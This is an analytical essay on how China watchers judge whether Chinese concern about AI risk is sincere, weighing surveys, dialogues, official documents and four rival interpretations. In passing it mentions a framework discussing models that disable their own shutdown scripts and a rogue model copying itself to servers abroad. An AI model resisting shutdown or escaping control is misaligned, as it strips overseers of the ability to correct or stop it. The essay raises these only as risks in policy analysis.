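Interviews and small surveys can reveal opinions that people do not publish. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes asking roughly a dozen people who advise the Chinese government and companies to rank seven AI risks by how much each worried them over the coming decade. The effect on jobs rose from sixth in early 2024 to second in early 2026, when it was almost level with misinformation and far ahead of the other five risks, including catastrophic risk.

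Sheehan calls the exercise "very unscientific" and says nothing guarantees that the rankings match people's real beliefs. With only a dozen participants, changing a few of them could move a risk several places. A ranking also doesn't measure how worried anyone is, because a person who fears catastrophe may still expect unemployment to do more harm by 2036.

Sheehan therefore compares the result with official documents. The 2024 version of the AI Safety Governance Framework said mildly that AI would change traditional views of employment. A year later, the second version described a "significant decline in demand for traditional labor". The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 called for assessments of the risk to jobs. These changes make it more likely that concern really grew, but they also mean that job losses had become an approved subject by 2026, so some of the change in ranking could be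 due to greater freedom to discuss them. The change is still probably mostly real, since wages and hiring had been weak for years and many Chinese people were openly anxious about work.

Sheehan's account is also a good example of how to handle hearsay. Several influential people told him that the turning point for officials was public anger in 2024 over driverless taxis in Wuhan. One source added that taxi drivers had paralysed the service by ordering rides and cancelling them. Sheehan searched for a record of this, found none, and presents it as a possible rumour. He is more confident that the affair changed official thinking, because different people told him so at different times. But they belong to a small policy community and could all have been repeating the same story.

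### Private conversations with foreigners

Tsinghua CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University, has published a participant's description of unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts. The talks have continued quietly despite political tension, and cover loss of control, cyberattacks, biological risks and what each side means by its terms. Participants can test ideas without committing their governments to them, and can admit doubts they would not publish.

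Chinese experts who meet foreign safety researchers usually have permission to do so and an interest in the subject. CnAISDA, for example, sends experts who have spoken about AI risk for years. Concern about AI risk is therefore much more common at these meetings than among Chinese AI researchers generally.

Journalists can form opposite impressions depending on whom they interview. On the podcast Uncanny Valley, the WIRED reporter Will Knight discussed a trip to China that led to an article headlined "I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too". Lily Kuo reported in The Straits Times that many people in China found doomsday warnings remote. Both accounts can be accurate if leading experts are more worried than the people around them.

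The people who build the models also seem less worried. At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, Graylin and colleagues heard that loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities, although some safety institutions were paying it more attention. Several people argued that if the US government really cared about safety, it would let China have more computing power, because laboratories that are short of it cut corners on safety. A shortage may have that effect, but Chinese laboratories would also want visitors from an American institute to report this argument at home.

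Laboratory leaders also said the government was not pressing them to stop releasing open models, although officials were reportedly considering export limits at the time. Graylin suggests that the leaders did not know, that officials disagreed among themselves, or that the planned limits were narrow. The last explanation fits best, because the eventual controls did not end open releases. But the leaders may also have known and preferred not to tell a foreigner.

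Silence would be understandable, because contact with foreigners is a security matter. HRIC describes an analysis of three years of WeChat posts by the Ministry of State Security, which found that the ministry's idea of what foreign spies might be after had widened to include dating apps and sea turtles. A researcher reading such posts could well wonder whether discussing a laboratory's safety tests would count. In a 2025 survey, foreign correspondents in China reported being harassed and denied access on a growing range of topics. Experts with permission to attend a dialogue run less risk, but they may still have to account afterwards for what they said.

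### Checks on what experts say

Texts written before a subject became political are a useful check, because their authors could not have been following a later policy. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* shows that Huang Tiejun was hopeful in his 2015 article. He expected a "superbrain" to be less narrow-minded than people, though he was unsure whether it would bring angels or devils. By 2021 he and his co-authors were listing "uncontrollability of consciousness" among the sources of risk. His concern had therefore grown before China joined the Bletchley declaration in 2023 and AI safety became part of its diplomacy. He has also predicted since 2015 that such AI will arrive around 2045, so he does not seem to adjust his views to fashion. But few Chinese scientists wrote about the subject that early, and those who did are unlikely to be typical.

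Most of the statements in the essay are in Chinese, and many come from speeches that were given to entirely Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad. The scientists were therefore unlikely to be trying to impress foreigners, but they could still have been trying to impress officials or funders in the room.

Interviewers can also compare what people say in private with what they have published. Someone who is more worried in private has probably softened their published work. Finding someone who is less worried in private would be stronger evidence. If a scientist who has warned about loss of control in print tells a visiting safety researcher that the danger is exaggerated, the published warning was probably positioning, because the visitor would have preferred to hear it again.

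## Where China watchers disagree

China watchers read the same documents and sometimes interview the same people, but they give foreign governments conflicting advice. Some conclude that Chinese concern about dangerous AI is real and growing. Others think the party mainly wants to control what AI tells people, or that Chinese warnings are diplomacy aimed at foreigners. Several believe Chinese scientists' warnings but doubt that anyone powerful will act on them. Some analysts hold more than one of these views.

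### The case that concern is real and growing

In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) described "mounting evidence" that China shared Western scientists' fears of catastrophe. He first cited Chinese scientists. In their 2021 paper, Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and others warned that an AI able to improve itself might far surpass people, and that without countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". In October 2023, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan joined foreign scientists in a paper where they mentioned human extinction and asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

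Sheehan then looked for the same ideas in official documents. The 2021 ethical norms, from the committee that Xue chaired, called for human control, and Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 repeated the call in almost the same words. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a party meeting that sets economic and social policy for several years, called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*.

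The plenum did not define *anquan*, so Sheehan studied the surrounding text. The clause was in a subsection on public security that also covered disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biological hazards. AI-generated content appeared in a different section. He concluded that the clause concerned large-scale threats to the public rather than political content. Official commentary was less clear. One explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while an article in *People's Daily* called for research on keeping large general-purpose models safe and controllable.

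If Sheehan's reading is right, the clause is probably not mainly about censorship, but that does not establish that the party meant loss of control. Concern about a software fault shutting down a power grid would fit just as well next to disaster relief. His Carnegie colleague Scott Singer read more into the clause, writing in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI’s Frontier* (2024) that the plenum had underscored the need for a regulatory body focused on AI safety. Sheehan's translation mentions only a "supervision and regulation system", which could mean new rules enforced by the agencies that already regulate AI.

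Two members of Concordia AI, the private Beijing group, made a similar case in a 2024 podcast for the Carnegie Council, a New York ethics institute separate from Sheehan's employer. Kwan Yee Ng said Beijing regulates AI to protect social stability and economic growth, but also out of "genuine concern about AI safety", a reason she thought people overlook. She cited an April 2023 Politburo meeting that called for both developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) and preventing its risks. Her colleague Brian Tse argued that officials could easily extend the tools they had built to control content. For example, if they began to worry about models that help people make dangerous chemicals, they could add that risk to the checks companies already face when they register.

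Sheehan said in advance that his case would be stronger if China made tests of advanced models part of binding rules or, better still, set up a counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. China now has a counterpart, CnAISDA, but it does not test models, and tests for loss of control are still voluntary. Since 2024, official language about AI risk has strengthened more than developers' duties have. This is consistent with real but modest concern, and also with a government that finds the language useful.

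### Skepticism or rejection?

By late 2026 the debate had shifted to whether China would consider slowing AI development. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) disputes the idea that Beijing has rejected safety cooperation outright. It describes most of the Chinese technology and policy community as sceptical, either of Dario Amodei's motives or of whether his plan could work.

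Sheehan and Zhuang's best evidence is the timing of the official response. In June and July, Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies all said that safety might require slower development. Chinese media gave these statements some coverage, and the government made no official statement. The official attacks came only after Amodei's September essay, which combined a similar proposal with a warning about the Chinese Communist Party. *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War script". Sheehan and Zhuang conclude that the party was mainly responding to the attack on itself.

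The comparison is useful but imperfect. Amodei's essay was also more detailed than the summer statements, and other company heads endorsed it within hours, so Beijing had more reason to reply regardless of what the essay said about China. Officials may also have stayed silent in July because they did not take the idea seriously.

Sheehan and Zhuang also report private conversations in which some influential members of China's AI policy community showed growing concern and an interest in slowing development as one possible response. Outsiders cannot check how many people said this or how firmly. The tone of the Chinese business press, which Sheehan and Zhuang found mostly factual, is weak evidence too. Yaqiu Wang's *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026) attributes the quiet of that debate to "control, not consent". If she is right, neutral articles are as consistent with unspoken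 support for a slowdown as with unspoken opposition to it.

Plainer opposition came two weeks later at a forum in Hong Kong, where, Faisal reports, Gao said that China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another". He wanted regulation to concentrate on making systems trustworthy. Gao was one of the scientists whose earlier warnings Sheehan had relied on most. He rejected a slowdown but not safety work, a distinction often lost in foreign headlines.

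### The case that "safety" means party control

Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, challenged the optimists in mid-2025. He named Sheehan, Singer and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Colville thought all three had wrongly inferred shared aims from shared vocabulary.

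He based his case on standards for generative AI that the internet regulator released in spring 2025. A developer has to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language and type of content its service offers, and update it at least monthly. The questions must test for 31 risks. Some match international practice, but the first on the list are violations of "core socialist values", including "undermining national unity". A body that helped draft the standards also helped write sample questions. In those questions, human rights advocacy counts as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's move to democracy as a threat to national unity.

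Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving the culture of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named no programmes and praised the government's protection of ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model suggested some programmes but also recommended official initiatives. When asked about democratisation in Taiwan, Zhipu's model denied that any such process existed.

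The tests are easy to repeat and show that political rules shape the models' answers. Sheehan would not dispute this, since he wrote in 2024 that China's early algorithm evaluations were meant to stop politically sensitive and otherwise harmful content. Analysts disagree over whether *anquan* also means something else in other documents, and asking chatbots about topics such as the Uyghurs can't settle that question.

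Colville tries to connect the standards to the AI Safety Commitments through the people involved. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the commitments in December 2024 had contributed to the standards, as had two scientists who had written a paper on international AI safety with Sheehan and Singer. He infers that the companies probably used "safety" in their pledge in the same sense as in the standards. But companies have good commercial reasons to help write rules they must follow, and they can use *anquan* for censorship in one document and for dangerous capabilities in another. The two scientists' involvement also supports Sheehan's side, because it shows that people who worry about catastrophic risks help draft official standards.

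Colville is more convincing about priorities. A company cannot legally launch a public chatbot in China until it has registered the model and met the regulator's standards, but it can break the 2024 pledge without losing its licence to operate. Tse's point about extending these tools is still plausible, but because officials could add loss of control to the required tests, the fact that they have not is stronger evidence of their priorities.

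He also has an objection that would remain even with better evidence about Chinese intentions. Some Western safety researchers count an authoritarian government's use of AI to control public opinion among the catastrophic risks. On that view, a model that passes Beijing's political tests is part of the danger, even if the regulator sincerely calls it safe.

### Control against speed

Channing Lee works for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American group concerned with technological competition. In SCSP's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), she accepts that China is debating AI but argues that its debate differs from America's. Americans argue over how fast to develop models given how well they can test and secure them. In China, she writes, the main tension is between the rapid adoption of AI and the party's control over information, data and society.

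Lee associates control with the Ministry of State Security and the internet regulator, and adoption with the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy. She adds that the division is imperfect, since the industry ministry helped issue rules on labelling AI content. She relies mainly on the September essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen warned that a convincing fake involving a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. He called for stronger party leadership, closer monitoring and Chinese technology, but did not suggest slowing development.

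Singer and Sheehan had described something similar in July 2025, when they wrote that control and growth had competed in Chinese AI policy since 2017. In their account, the balance shifts as China's leaders reassess the economy and their technological position relative to other countries. This could explain the safety language of 2026 without any new fear. If leaders feel that China has nearly caught up, they can talk about control again. Lee and the two Carnegie researchers therefore agree on much of the domestic picture. They differ mainly in how much weight they give to the accompanying concern about loss of control.

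Lee's account explains what the government enforces. The 2026 enforcement campaign targeted content and registration, and no binding rules cover models that companies use only internally. The account explains the newest official guidance less well. The internet regulator is central to the "control" side, yet it supervised the safety framework that discusses models disabling their own shutdown scripts. Lee mentions the framework but thinks the people behind such work have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries.

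Lee also questions the phrase Xi used in Washington in September, when he said that AI must stay under human control. "Whose control?" she asks. In Sheehan's account, the phrase came from a committee of scientists and moved up to the leadership, which suggests concern about machines. Lee thinks it could equally refer to the party's control over the people who use them. Both readings can be true, since a government that wants to command everything within its borders has reason to worry about machines that disobey, even if disobedient citizens worry it more.

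Policymakers' confidence that they can control AI may matter more here than how they define control. Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA. In an article carried by The Straits Times, Beijing's imagined response to a rogue system is to pull the plug, cut off the internet and detain those responsible. That could work on a model in a Chinese data centre but would do little about one that had already copied itself to servers abroad, so leaders who rely on this remedy may be sincere but mistaken about the danger.

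### The case that the warnings are for foreigners

The most sceptical analysts argue that China can talk about AI safety without giving anything up. In their view, rules for chatbots are no more an offer to limit advanced AI than inspecting nuclear power stations is an offer to give up nuclear weapons. Chinese scientists who want foreign co-authors and invitations also learn which phrases foreigners like to hear, as scientists elsewhere do. A slowdown would be especially unattractive to a country that is behind. Sheehan himself noted that Chinese policy advisers often repeat a party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

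Specialists tend to apply this argument to particular acts. Sheehan conceded that China could have signed the Bletchley declaration only to keep its place in international talks. Singer, Elmgren and Guest explained official backing for CnAISDA in a similar way, and the American analyst quoted by Axios thought China used AI talks mostly to gather information. If Thomas Mahnken's suspicion about the missing Chinese conversation was right, nearly all of China's safety language would be meant for foreign audiences.

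Chinese-language sources are the main evidence against this view. Zeng Yi's January interview was more alarming in Chinese than in English, and the November *Qiushi* article that warned about human survival appeared in a party journal for domestic readers. Ordinary readers are also interested. In January an influential WeChat account summarised Amodei's long essay on AI risk a day after he published it, and Duff found the summary faithful and earnest. The 2023 draft rules on generative AI also put burdens on Chinese developers that no foreign audience required.

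A sceptic can fairly reply that the 2023 rules were about content, and that a popular article about Amodei reveals nothing about the leadership. But the sceptic is then questioning which risks the leaders fear, and no longer claiming that safety language is mainly for foreigners. The foreign-audience theory is the weakest of the four positions as a general account of Chinese writing on AI, though it is much more convincing about CnAISDA.

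Some supporters of an international agreement share the cynicism about Beijing's motives but think those motives could lead it to accept a deal. If Beijing fears that powerful AI will cause unrest, it might welcome limits on American models as well as Chinese ones, even if no one in the Politburo believes in rogue superintelligence. The sceptics' best answer is that China wants to lead in AI, so its leaders would see a freeze as accepting second place. The two sides disagree here about whether Beijing values stability more than leading in AI, and its published warnings offer little evidence either way.

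### The case that experts are sincere but weak

Many of the same facts could be explained more simply if Chinese scientists mean what they write but lack the power to change policy. Lee accepts that safety work at Shanghai AI Laboratory and in Chinese companies is real. But she argues that developers worry less immediately about distant catastrophes than about publishing something politically sensitive, which could endanger the whole business. She also finds little sign in public military doctrine that anyone in the armed forces wants restraint. Elmgren and colleagues likewise note that CnAISDA has limited resources.

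Persuading regulators might not be enough either. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about how AI treaties might fail in China, argues that Chinese regulators lack the independence to apply national law consistently, let alone an international treaty. It cites Concordia AI's own 2025 survey, which called enforcement of AI rules "selective and uneven". But weak regulators are a reason to expect sudden change as well as inaction, because they would struggle to resist Xi if he decided that loss of control was urgent.

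Sheehan makes the main opposing argument, that senior academics in China often have a stronger voice in policy than their American counterparts, because they fill government advisory committees and company heads are less able to shape public debate. As of 2024, Gao was the only scientist who had led a Politburo study session on AI. The phrase about human control passed from Xue's committee to Xi, which is good evidence that advisers can influence official wording.

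It is weaker evidence that they can persuade leaders to give something up, because the phrase required nothing of anyone. Gao, the adviser with the best-documented access to the Politburo, was also one of the calmer ones. At a Shanghai conference in July 2024, he called AGI a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen wanted research to shift urgently towards safety. Leaders may listen most to experts who already agree with them, in which case even very senior scientists could have little success with an unwelcome warning.

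A clear test would be a case where scientists asked for something that ministries opposed and got it. The protections for delivery couriers in the 2021 algorithm rules come close, but they addressed a visible problem that had already angered the public. There is no known equivalent for loss of control.

### Do China's leaders expect the same kind of AI?

China watchers disagree partly about what Chinese leaders expect AI to become. Someone who expects it to remain a useful tool has little reason to fear that it will escape. Derek Thompson (2026) asked a dozen specialists about the subject in September for *How China Thinks About AI*. Sheehan told him that Americans interpret each new result or accident as a sign of how near AGI is, whereas China's political leaders don't judge events in terms of AGI. They see AI mainly as a way to improve many industries, though it is now the technology they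 care about most.

Company leaders seem more ambitious. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington economics think tank, called himself an "outlier" for believing that Chinese firms are serious about AGI and about AI that improves itself. Some evidence supports him. In leaked May 2026 remarks to investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he was devoted to building AGI. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". He has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence far beyond it.

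Greater ambition does not necessarily bring more safety work. According to Chorzempa, Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers that can use American solutions to the hard problems of alignment and security. A laboratory with that view could sincerely consider loss of control a serious danger and still spend little on preventing it.

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab says Chinese researchers tend to imagine AGI arriving gradually, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans more often imagine software suddenly improving itself. She thinks each country may be imagining the future that suits what it already has, since China is strong in robotics and short of chips. People who expect gradual change may also expect time to correct mistakes, and would then see less need for an early slowdown, even if they took the eventual danger as seriously as Amodei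 does.

### Disagreements about facts and about method

China watchers often mean different people when they say "China". Colville is writing mainly about the internet regulator, Lee about powerful ministries, and Sheehan about scientists and advisers as well as the leadership. The regulator could care most about political content while several advisers fear human extinction. Clark's claim that "China cares" is hard to assess because he doesn't say who in China cares.

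The watchers also value different kinds of text. Colville looks at what companies must do today. This is the better way to judge present priorities, but it favours older and more settled concerns, because regulators take years to turn a worry into a binding standard. Sheehan looks for new language, which is better for guessing what might become a priority next. This method picks up growing concern early, but it also picks up ideas that never lead to anything.

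| Disagreement | Fact or method? | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What the 2024 plenum meant by AI *anquan* | Fact | Detailed rules for the oversight system it called for |
| Whether leaders expect AI that surpasses people | Fact | Central party documents that plan for it |
| Whether enforced standards count for more than new voluntary guidance | Method | Saying whether the question is about today's priorities or future ones |
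| Whether to trust private conversations | Method | Recording predictions from them and checking the results |
| Whether scientists' warnings predict leaders' decisions | Both | Cases in which leaders accepted or refused advice that carried a price |

More documents will help settle the factual disputes, but not Colville and Sheehan's disagreement about method, because each can count any new text among the documents he already considers more important. They could still agree on predictions that would test their methods. For instance, if binding rules on testing for loss of control appear by the end of 2028, Sheehan's method will have detected something that Colville's missed. If voluntary guidance keeps growing and the required tests remain focused on political content, Colville will have the better case.

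### When motives matter for an agreement

Singer's 2024 article shows why a diplomat might not care who is right about sincerity. He acknowledged that China and Britain have clashing values, and that Chinese rules on AI content conflict with free expression. But neither government wants terrorists to use an AI model to build a biological weapon, or an AI system in its power grid to deceive the operators. He thought the two governments could cooperate on such dangers without trusting each other in general.

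A government's motives for joining an agreement start to matter when one side can cheat. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agreement requires China to test its models before release, which imposes a burden of 6 points. A government that mostly fears accidents gains 8 points from added safety and 2 from international reputation. For one that mostly wants reputation, those gains are reversed. If either government cheats, it avoids the burden but loses the safety benefit, and it keeps the reputation benefit only if nobody finds out.

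| Government | Complies | Cheats in secret | Cheats and is caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly fears accidents | 8 + 2 − 6 = 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Mostly wants reputation | 2 + 8 − 6 = 4 | 8 | 0 |

Both governments would sign, because complying is worth 4 points to each and refusing is worth nothing. If cheating would go undetected, only the government that wants reputation would gain by it. If inspectors were certain to catch it, both would do better by complying. The less outsiders can verify, the more they need to know about motives, which are the hardest thing to learn from Chinese texts.

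This makes it especially important to fund research on ways to check developers' safety tests without spreading dangerous technology, which the scientists asked governments to do and Singer supported. The scientists also proposed emergency arrangements between countries' safety authorities. These would need less checking, because warning another country about an escaped model is in the sender's own interest if the model could do damage at home.

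The September summit followed a similar pattern. Lee reports that Washington and Beijing agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for communicating about incidents, but neither agreed to slow down. Leaders could use such a channel whether they fear AI itself, unrest or embarrassment. A joint slowdown would require much more of both governments, and each would have to trust that the other was not continuing in secret.

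Colville's worry would remain even if inspections were perfect. An agreement to make models "safe" could require each country to follow its own standards, and China's include political obedience. Negotiators can avoid this by naming the specific danger, such as help with making pathogens, and leaving the word *anquan* out of the operative text.

### What the watchers have at stake

China watchers also have interests that may affect their readings. Sheehan and Singer favour careful engagement with China, and Singer's article urged a British foreign secretary to pursue it. Their case is stronger if somebody in Beijing shares their concerns. Sheehan also relies on Chinese advisers, who could stop talking to him if he embarrassed them. Colville and Wang study censorship and repression, so they are quick to notice political control and may overlook other motives. SCSP works on competition with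 China, and its outlook fits an account in which Beijing cares more about party control than about dangerous models.

Campaigners select evidence more openly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants an international halt to superintelligence development, collected Chinese statements of concern in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). It is useful for finding quotations, but it can't show how common such statements are. Others gain from emphasising rivalry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea of an American race with China back to 2017 and notes that the defence contractor Booz Allen sponsored an early article promoting it. A company that sells AI to the armed forces benefits if officials believe that China will never restrain itself.

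Funding could influence any of these groups, but a report's funding does not show that it is wrong. Readers can learn more from what China watchers admit against their own case. Sheehan's concession about Bletchley and Lee's statement that Chinese companies' safety work is real are stronger evidence than the same remarks would be from their opponents. Colville also writes that scientists on both sides are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks.

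Concordia AI's position is the most complicated because the group itself works under the constraints that analysts have to allow for. Tse said in the Carnegie Council podcast that the group wrote its first survey of Chinese AI safety for foreign readers and hoped to encourage cooperation. The survey appeared while British officials were debating whether to invite China to the Bletchley summit. Concordia publicly supported the invitation, and Tse attended. A survey that found little concern in China would have weakened the group's argument.

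Before publishing, Concordia consulted experts and supporters in China to check that the survey matched their understanding. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it also gives people who depend on the party-state a chance to suggest softer wording. The survey leaves out military AI, which Ng described as somewhat outside the group's expertise. That is enough to explain the omission, but a cautious organisation in Beijing would leave the topic out even if it had the expertise, so one cannot tell from the omission whether political pressure played a part.

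Concordia AI publishes unwelcome findings. Ng said that Chinese companies had been more passive than Western ones about governing advanced risks, and Concordia reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had given loss of control a medium-to-low priority. It has also described enforcement as "selective and uneven". These examples show that Concordia is more than a mouthpiece, but they all concern companies, institutes and regulators, and none blames the top leadership. Foreign readers can put considerable trust in what Concordia reports about Chinese documents and tests, which they can usually check, but they will need other sources for criticism of Xi or of state surveillance.
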